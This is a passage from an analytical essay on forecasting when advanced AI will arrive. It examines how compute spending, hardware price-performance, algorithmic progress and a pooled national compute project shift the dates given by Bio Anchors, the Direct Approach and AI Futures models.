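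Berg and Ho also made a second estimate from the chips that US companies would own anyway. The hardware in place in 2025 was worth about $99 billion, and Nvidia's sales trend implied about $230 billion more each year. By the end of 2027 this would amount to 27 million H100 equivalents, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the speed of an H100 and the assumptions of their first estimate, the result is closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹. This agrees with their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which is about 500 times the compute used for Grok-3, the largest run known at the time.

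Supplying the electricity seemed manageable. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7, but companies were planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and generators for the project might cost only about $8 billion. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to obtain equipment or take power from nearby plants. The estimate depends on those emergency powers because large power stations have historically taken about five years to build.

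A project as expensive as Apollo would have spent about as much on AI hardware as US companies were expected to spend without it. Its two-year lead therefore comes from concentrating chips that would have existed anyway. Berg and Ho attribute about one year of that lead to pooling alone, which would give the largest project four to five times as much compute even if its biggest run used the usual fraction of it. The other year must come mainly from putting nearly all the chips into one run.

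Private spending has since overtaken Berg and Ho's assumptions about a national AI project. Worldwide AI capital spending is now about four times Apollo's peak in today's dollars. OpenAI alone plans to use more electricity in 2027 than Berg and Ho assumed for the whole national project, although it will spread that electricity over many sites and uses. If the world's stock of chips triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 60 million H100 equivalents. US companies owned roughly four fifths of the stock in 2024, according to Dean's figures. The US government could then pool more than 27 million chips by the end of 2026, one year earlier than Berg and Ho assumed.

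### Entering a state programme in a model

It makes sense to raise the spending cap if the government would pay for a run that no company could afford. If a whole year of Apollo-scale funding went into one run, the cap would rise from the $100 billion that Cotra thought a company could pay to $244 billion, which adds 0.39 OOM. Hardware and algorithms would take about eight months to add the same amount in the illustrative example. But the higher cap doesn't bring forward a threshold four OOM away, because that threshold is crossed before spending reaches the old cap. Starting from today's run costs, spending in the example takes more than five years to reach $100 billion. In Bio Anchors itself, a programme of Apollo's size fits under the existing cap.

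If the government instead adds money while private spending is still growing, the level of spending jumps. The size of the jump depends on who receives the money. An extra $244 billion a year raises worldwide AI capital spending by about a quarter, or 0.09 OOM, which brings AI forward by about five weeks if every developer benefits equally. If all of it went to a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute, that company's budget would rise almost sixfold, or 0.77 OOM, which would bring AI forward by about nine months.

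Those nine months assume that the government's contribution grows along with the company's own budget. Suppose instead that the contribution stays fixed at $244 billion while the company's budget grows 2.5-fold a year. After two years, the company spends $313 billion of its own money, and the government's contribution is worth only three months. After four years, it is worth less than three weeks. These figures treat each year's spending separately, so they leave out chips from earlier years that still work.

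Pooling requires no new spending. A fourfold to fivefold increase in training compute is 0.60 to 0.70 OOM, which brings AI forward by seven to eight months in the example. Berg and Ho's figure of about a year is longer because they measure progress along the trend in training compute, which grows fourfold a year, while the arrival date depends on effective compute, which grows faster. For the same reason, their full two-year lead, a sixteenfold increase in training compute, brings AI forward by only 1.2 years.

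The table shows how many years earlier AI arrives in each case. As before, algorithmic progress depends on compute growth only in the "linked" column. That column overstates the benefit of a sudden jump because algorithms take time to catch up. The cap has an effect only after spending has levelled off, and the other rows apply only before then.

| State programme | Extra compute for the largest run (OOM) | Independent | Linked |
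|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rises from $100 billion to $244 billion | 0.39 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| $244 billion a year, shared across the industry | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $244 billion a year, all to one company | 0.77 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Pooling, with the usual fraction used for the largest run | 0.60–0.70 | 0.6–0.7 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Berg and Ho's full project | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The linked figure for the full project is especially doubtful. A laboratory that puts nearly all its chips into one training run has few left for experiments, so its algorithms might improve more slowly for a while.

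### How much is there to pool?

A leading training run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity at the time, according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures. Using every chip in the world would have made the run 40 times larger, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. No government controls all those chips, and most are already used for other work. Serving users takes 60% to 80% of large developers' compute, so a national project that took every chip for 100 days would interrupt the services whose revenue pays for the next generation of chips.

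Pooling can also bring one country's project forward without changing when AI first arrives. Dean estimates that Chinese users had about 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024, but that Chinese efforts to develop AGI used only about 3% of the world total. He expects China to hold about 12% by the end of 2027 and to combine it in a single national effort, which would give Chinese AGI development roughly four times its earlier share. But he expects each of the two or three largest US companies to have 15% to 20% by then, so the Chinese project would still be smaller than its main competitors.

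Companies also pool chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, as part of a deal costing up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic had about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so this is an increase of about 30%, or six weeks of progress in the example. If a few companies end up with most of the world's chips, a government will gain less by merging those companies. Merging two companies with 40% of the chips each would only double the compute either had alone, which would bring AI forward by less than four months.

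### Higher prices, lost investment and borrowed time

When suppliers can't keep up with a surge in spending, compute grows by less than spending does. Prices for an hour of GPU time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI links mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that tripled its budget but paid 30% more for each chip-hour would get only 2.3 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports a May 2026 finding that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

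Dean traces the limits on chip supply to advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and to production of the fast memory itself. He expects these bottlenecks to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year through 2027. After that, a shortage of silicon wafers could cut growth to about 1.25-fold. Guaranteed government orders might persuade suppliers to build more factories, but the extra supply would take several years to arrive. With GATE's default adjustment costs, raising the world's chip budget by a quarter in a year when the stock of chips would otherwise double buys only about 8% more chips.

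Pooling avoids this problem because the chips already exist. A government that gives all its AI funding to one company gets a similar result, because that company can outbid the others for chips. The largest training run then grows much more than the total chip supply. Such a grant may make AI arrive sooner even if almost all of the money is absorbed by higher chip prices, which other buyers must also pay.

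Public money can also replace private money. If companies cut a dollar of their own spending for every two the government adds, an Apollo-sized programme raises industry spending by 12% instead of 24%, and the gain falls from five weeks to about two and a half. The risk is greater if the government takes over private data centres, because investors who expect this have less reason to build them. The pooled project could then start with fewer chips than the trend implies.

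A surge may also just bring forward spending that was coming anyway. Suppose the government completes Berg and Ho's run at the end of 2027 and then buys nothing more until the private trend catches up about two years later. Algorithms keep improving in the meantime. In the illustrative example, the project makes AI arrive earlier only if the threshold lies within about two OOM of what private developers could have reached at the time of the run.

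The national project would have to increase training compute by nearly three orders of magnitude in two and a half years. Developers may not be able to use so much compute so quickly, even if the chips and electricity are ready. Berg and Ho point out that developers normally scale up through experiments and smaller trial runs, each of which takes time. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than its developers expected, possibly for this reason. A war over Taiwan could make a government more willing to attempt such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of advanced chips. A modeller who adds a wartime programme should therefore assume slower growth in hardware.

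## Spending compared with algorithmic progress and hardware

Forecasters disagree about which input affects the arrival date most, partly because they have tested different changes. Slowing growth by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year has the same effect whichever input slows, so a ranking of the inputs mainly reflects how far apart two sets of estimates are.

The most detailed comparison uses forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, replaced the figures in Cotra's spreadsheet with these forecasts but kept her compute requirement. They relied mainly on the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Each relevant question was answered by 31 or 32 of them.

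### Bio Anchors with the tournament's forecasts

The tournament's questions only roughly matched Cotra's inputs. Forecasters predicted what the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050, how cheap computing hardware would be in those years, and how much less compute an image classifier would need by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar calculated the steady growth rates that would connect the median answers.

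| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years (0.12 OOM a year) | 8.4 years (0.04) |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷, raised to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years (0.12) | 4.1 years (0.07) |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years (0.09 to 0.15) | 1.6 years (0.19) |

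With all the superforecasters' inputs, the median moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The probability that somebody can afford the training by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%, and by 2100 from 78% to 60%. Hadshar also tried both ends of the superforecasters' ranges. The most aggressive inputs give a median of about 2065, still later than Cotra's, and the most conservative give a date after 2100.

Hadshar found that the growth rate of spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input, and that the falling price of compute accounts for much of the rest. The post doesn't give the medians that result from replacing one input at a time, but a hand calculation can estimate them from Cotra's original inputs, her median of 2052 and a 2.5-year halving time for the compute requirement.

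The calculation has to limit algorithmic progress to match the published date. If algorithms kept improving at the rate the superforecasters gave, the superforecasters' inputs would give a date of about 2060, thirty years too early. Limiting the improvement after 2025 to 2.5 orders of magnitude gives 2091. That limit was chosen to fit the published date, but Cotra did expect some of her biological anchors to leave less room for better algorithms. In Hadshar's own check, lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years barely changed the output, which also suggests that the speed of algorithmic progress matters little here.

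The middle column of the table uses Cotra's inputs, with one replaced by the superforecasters' figure. The last column uses the superforecasters' inputs, with one replaced by Cotra's.

| Input changed | Cotra's version (2052) becomes | Superforecasters' version (2091) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of spending | 2063 | 2064 |
| Growth of FLOP per dollar | 2067 | 2071 |
| Starting cost of the largest run | 2056 | 2077 |
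| Starting FLOP per dollar | 2050 | 2093 |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 2052 | 2091 |

In Cotra's version, slower hardware progress delays the date by 15 years and slower spending growth delays it by 11. Spending has a smaller effect because her budgets reach their ceiling around 2047 anyway. In the superforecasters' version, spending never gets near the ceiling. Restoring Cotra's spending growth brings the date forward by 27 years, while restoring her hardware progress brings it forward by 20. Hadshar also ranks spending above hardware.

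The delays from replacing each input separately add up to 28 years, but replacing all of them together delays the date by 39 years. Slow spending growth delays the date more when hardware is also improving slowly, because each missing order of magnitude of compute takes longer to make up.

The superforecasters did not forecast any of these dates themselves. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey's criterion for transformative AI was world output exceeding its previous record by more than 15% in a year, which differs slightly from Cotra's milestone. Even so, the superforecasters would probably have rejected some of the model's other assumptions.

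### The same forecasts in the Direct Approach

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with Epoch AI's model as it stood in August 2023. The superforecasters' inputs move the median arrival date from 2036 to 2065, and the tournament experts' inputs move it to 2052. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 falls from 70% to 38% with the superforecasters' inputs and to 49% with the experts'.

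Spending growth again has the largest effect, but algorithmic progress is a close second. Epoch's interval for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6.4% to 11%. At the midpoints, the superforecasters expected about 0.17 OOM a year less from spending than Epoch did. Their range for algorithmic progress was 0.09 to 0.20 OOM a year, compared with Epoch's 0.21 to 0.65. After Epoch's adjustment for potentially transformative systems, that difference is about 0.19 OOM a year. The two differences are almost equal, so similar effects are unsurprising.

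The starting budget hardly matters in this model. The superforecasters' $35 million is 0.23 OOM below Epoch's $60 million, and growth at Epoch's rates would make up the difference in about four months.

Epoch's current inputs would make the ranking clearer. Since the October 2023 revision, Epoch's central rate of spending growth has been 0.43 orders of magnitude a year above the superforecasters' rate, while the gap in algorithmic progress has widened only to about 0.24. Spending would therefore matter much more for nearby thresholds, but less for distant ones because it soon reaches the ceiling on Epoch's path.

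### How the spending forecasts turned out

The superforecasters' estimate of $35 million for 2024 was probably too low when they made it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, although nobody outside OpenAI could easily have known that. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a follow-up giving Hadshar's personal view, discusses the forecasts for 2030, which had a median of about $100 million and a 95th percentile of $250 million.

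By July 2026, the record cost was $500 million to $600 million, more than twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030. On their median path, costs started at $35 million in 2024 and doubled every 8.4 years, so they would not reach the 2026 record until 2057. That path was about thirteen times too low for 2026, a much larger error than Cotra's.

Many of the superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some thought that the largest runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting costs, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the cost of larger models. That last argument assumes developers would save the money, but they spent it on still larger runs, so a modeller shouldn't assume that progress in hardware and algorithms will reduce spending.

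One commenter on Hadshar's follow-up defends the forecasts as low but not ridiculous, since the tournament predated ChatGPT and Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI. Another replies that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in compute, so a single run costing several hundred million dollars should have seemed possible in 2022.

Hadshar's own best guesses were much closer to Cotra's. Hadshar put the cost of 2025's largest training run at $650 million, with spending doubling every three years, and assumed a faster fall in the compute requirement. These inputs give a 53% chance that the training is affordable by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's 46%, because cheaper compute and better algorithms more than offset the lower spending.

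### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He judges the report's premises impressively correct but its forecast of AI's arrival twenty years too late, and attributes the error mainly to algorithms improving faster than Cotra expected.

A rough check supports this explanation. A halving time of 2.5 years means algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year. Algorithms would have to improve about 3.9-fold a year for effective compute to grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, with everything else as forecast. That is close to the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Cotra also said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

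Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so the twenty-year error is uncertain. Alexander can compare the report's date only with newer forecasts, most of which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026). The growth rates are better evidence because analysts can already compare them with what happened.

It is also hard to know what Cotra would have forecast if she had started with a better estimate of algorithmic progress. A forecaster whose model gives a startlingly early date may make other inputs more cautious. Changing one input in the finished spreadsheet shows how the model's output changes without those adjustments.

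### Why the AI Futures median moved five years

The AI Futures group has published a detailed comparison of two of its models, the one that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and the AI Futures Model of that December. The comparison uses a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as an AI project in which every programmer was as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.

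With Lifland's median parameters, this milestone arrives in January 2027 in the earlier model and December 2031 in the later one. Both dates assume that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. If the earlier model uses exponential growth, its date is September 2028 and the difference shrinks to a little over three years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year shift as follows:

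| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Early AI systems speed up research less | 2 years |
| The leading project's compute and workforce grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Software progress depends on experiment compute | 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates | 1 year |

Spending therefore directly accounts for at most about one of the five years, because that year also includes slower hiring. The year of delay attributed to experiment compute comes from correcting the earlier model, which had treated labour as the only input to software progress, and not from a lower spending forecast. The correction also made the milestone more sensitive to any future spending cut.

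The two years from weaker automation come from two errors in the earlier model. It didn't properly account for software improvements becoming harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, the model permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency. It also overestimated how much AI systems would help before they became superhuman coders, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate.

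Most of the shift came from better modelling rather than new data. The clearest exception is 0.6 years of the "other parameters" row, which came from time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The four effects in the breakdown are not fully independent, because slower compute growth delays the forecast arrival date more once research depends on experiments.

The breakdown covers what changed between the models, not what drives progress within either one. In most simulations with the later model, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI. But software progress depends on experiment compute, so its large share doesn't mean that spending is unimportant.

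Davidson's comparison of his model with Bio Anchors gives a similar ranking, in which AI's contribution to research and the economy matters about three times as much as faster budget growth. Such a ranking is harder to apply to GATE because its planner chooses how fast spending grows, so an analyst could rank only inputs such as the discount rate or the cost of a rapid build-out.

### How uncertain each growth rate is

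Estimates from 2025 and 2026 give a fairly narrow range for spending growth. The record cost of a training run has doubled about once a year since GPT-4 (0.30 orders of magnitude a year), while *AI in 2030* uses 2.5-fold annual growth (0.40). For hardware, Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year (0.11), and Nesov assumes 40% more (0.15).

The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year (0.54 orders of magnitude), with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The AI Futures group's median estimate for OpenAI since 2023 is tenfold a year (1.0 orders of magnitude). The two estimates also use different data and definitions, so statistical uncertainty isn't the only reason they differ.

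Analysts can reduce their uncertainty about today's rate by collecting better data. How the rate will change is a separate uncertainty, because even a perfect measurement of this year's spending wouldn't show whether investors will withdraw next year. The table gives both uncertainties in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year.

| Input | Central value | Estimates of today's rate | Possible future rate |
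|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.48 |
| Hardware price-performance | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.54 | 0.54 to 1.0 (interval 0.28 to 1.57) | 0.27 to 1.08 |

The central values add up to 1.02 OOM a year, almost the same as the 1.03 in Alexander's retrospective. The future ranges are scenarios, not confidence intervals. Spending growth would be zero if budgets reached a limit, as Nesov expects after 2028. It would be 0.48 OOM a year if the cost of the largest run tripled every year, as OpenAI's compute bill recently did. The low hardware rate comes from the superforecasters, and the high one comes from Davidson's slides, which assume help from AI. The range for algorithms runs from half the central value to double it, but full automation of research could push the rate well above that.

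Each entry in the next table is the number of years between the earliest and latest arrival dates when one input varies and the others stay at their central values. With all inputs at their central values, the thresholds are 3.9 and 11.8 years away.

| What varies | 4 OOM away | 12 OOM away |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, estimates of today's rate | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Hardware, estimates of today's rate | 0.2 | 0.5 |
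| Algorithms, central estimates of today's rate | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Algorithms, full 95% interval | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Spending, future change | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Hardware, future change | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Algorithms, future change | 2.8 | 8.3 |

Algorithmic progress contributes by far the most uncertainty about current growth rates. Spending contributes almost as much as algorithmic progress to uncertainty about how those rates will change, because budgets could plausibly stop growing altogether. Hardware contributes much less than either in both cases, since its growth rate is lower and estimates of it differ less.

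The estimated effects of future spending changes would be larger if less compute also slowed algorithmic progress. The range for algorithms would then partly reflect uncertainty about spending, so ranking the two separately would make less sense.

### When a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress cancels out

The arrival date may be less uncertain than the wide interval for today's algorithmic progress suggests. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons already knows how fast capabilities have improved. If algorithms have improved faster than expected, each order of magnitude of effective compute must have lengthened time horizons by less, so the threshold is more orders of magnitude away. Because the observed trend is the same, the faster progress and the greater distance cancel out.

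Suppose the threshold is a time horizon 100 times today's. With Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.45, reaching it requires 4.4 OOM more effective compute, which takes 4.4 years at the central growth rates. If algorithms have instead improved tenfold a year, the slope that fits the same trend is 0.31, and the threshold requires 6.5 OOM. Effective compute also grows faster in that case, so the wait is still 4.4 years.

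The estimate of algorithmic progress still affects how long a spending slump would delay AI. If spending growth halves and algorithms keep improving at their old rate, AI arrives 0.9 years later under the central estimate. The delay is 0.6 years if algorithms improve tenfold a year and 1.3 years if they improve 1.9-fold. Two forecasters who expect AI in the same year can therefore disagree about the delay by a factor of about two.

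Bio Anchors doesn't have this protection, because it bases its compute requirement on the brain rather than on recent AI performance. Underestimating algorithmic progress makes its forecast date later, with no offsetting effect.

### The compute threshold

A commenter under Hadshar's follow-up argues that the compute requirement is by far the most important input. Replacing only Cotra's distribution over requirements with one the commenter finds reasonable gives a median arrival date of about 2030. A more extreme distribution could make the date arbitrarily late.

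Hadshar agrees that the compute requirement is more subjective than the other inputs and affects the result more, but points out that the others still matter a great deal to anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution. Another commenter adds that even someone who assumes a much lower requirement would expect AI to arrive noticeably later under the superforecasters' figures, because spending would hardly increase.

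An error in the compute threshold shifts the arrival date more when spending and hardware grow slowly. If the threshold is set one order of magnitude too low, AI arrives about one year later than forecast at the current central growth rates, and nearly three years later at the rates Cotra assumes before spending reaches its ceiling. In the superforecasters' version, the delay is about nine years once algorithms have reached their assumed limit.

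Cotra's lowest and highest estimates of the threshold are 13 OOM apart, a gap that takes nearly 13 years to cross at the current central rates. That is longer than in any row of the previous table, although Cotra gives the extremes much less weight than the middle.

Forecasts that use time horizons instead of the brain are also uncertain about how much compute is needed. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one month or of a hundred years, which is 1,200 times longer. If the horizon grows by 0.45 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of effective compute, the longer horizon requires 6.8 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, or nearly seven years of progress at the central rates.

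The assumed shape of the time-horizon trend also moves the date by about five years, without any change in spending. Kokotajlo's parameters give an Automated Coder in 2029 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially. With exponential growth and his other parameters unchanged, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2034. If horizons instead double every four months, as they appeared to in 2025, exponential growth gives 2030.

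The AI Futures group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming, and assumes that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus one, so that AI that provides no help counts as zero. Recent data suggest a doubling time of 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo uses a median of five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think progress has been slower.

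If the uplift were 2 today, an Automated Coder would arrive in about 15 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or in about 21 months with a doubling time of five months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, would add three or four months at the slower pace. The extrapolation has no separate input for spending, so a user who expected a funding bust would have to lengthen the doubling time manually.
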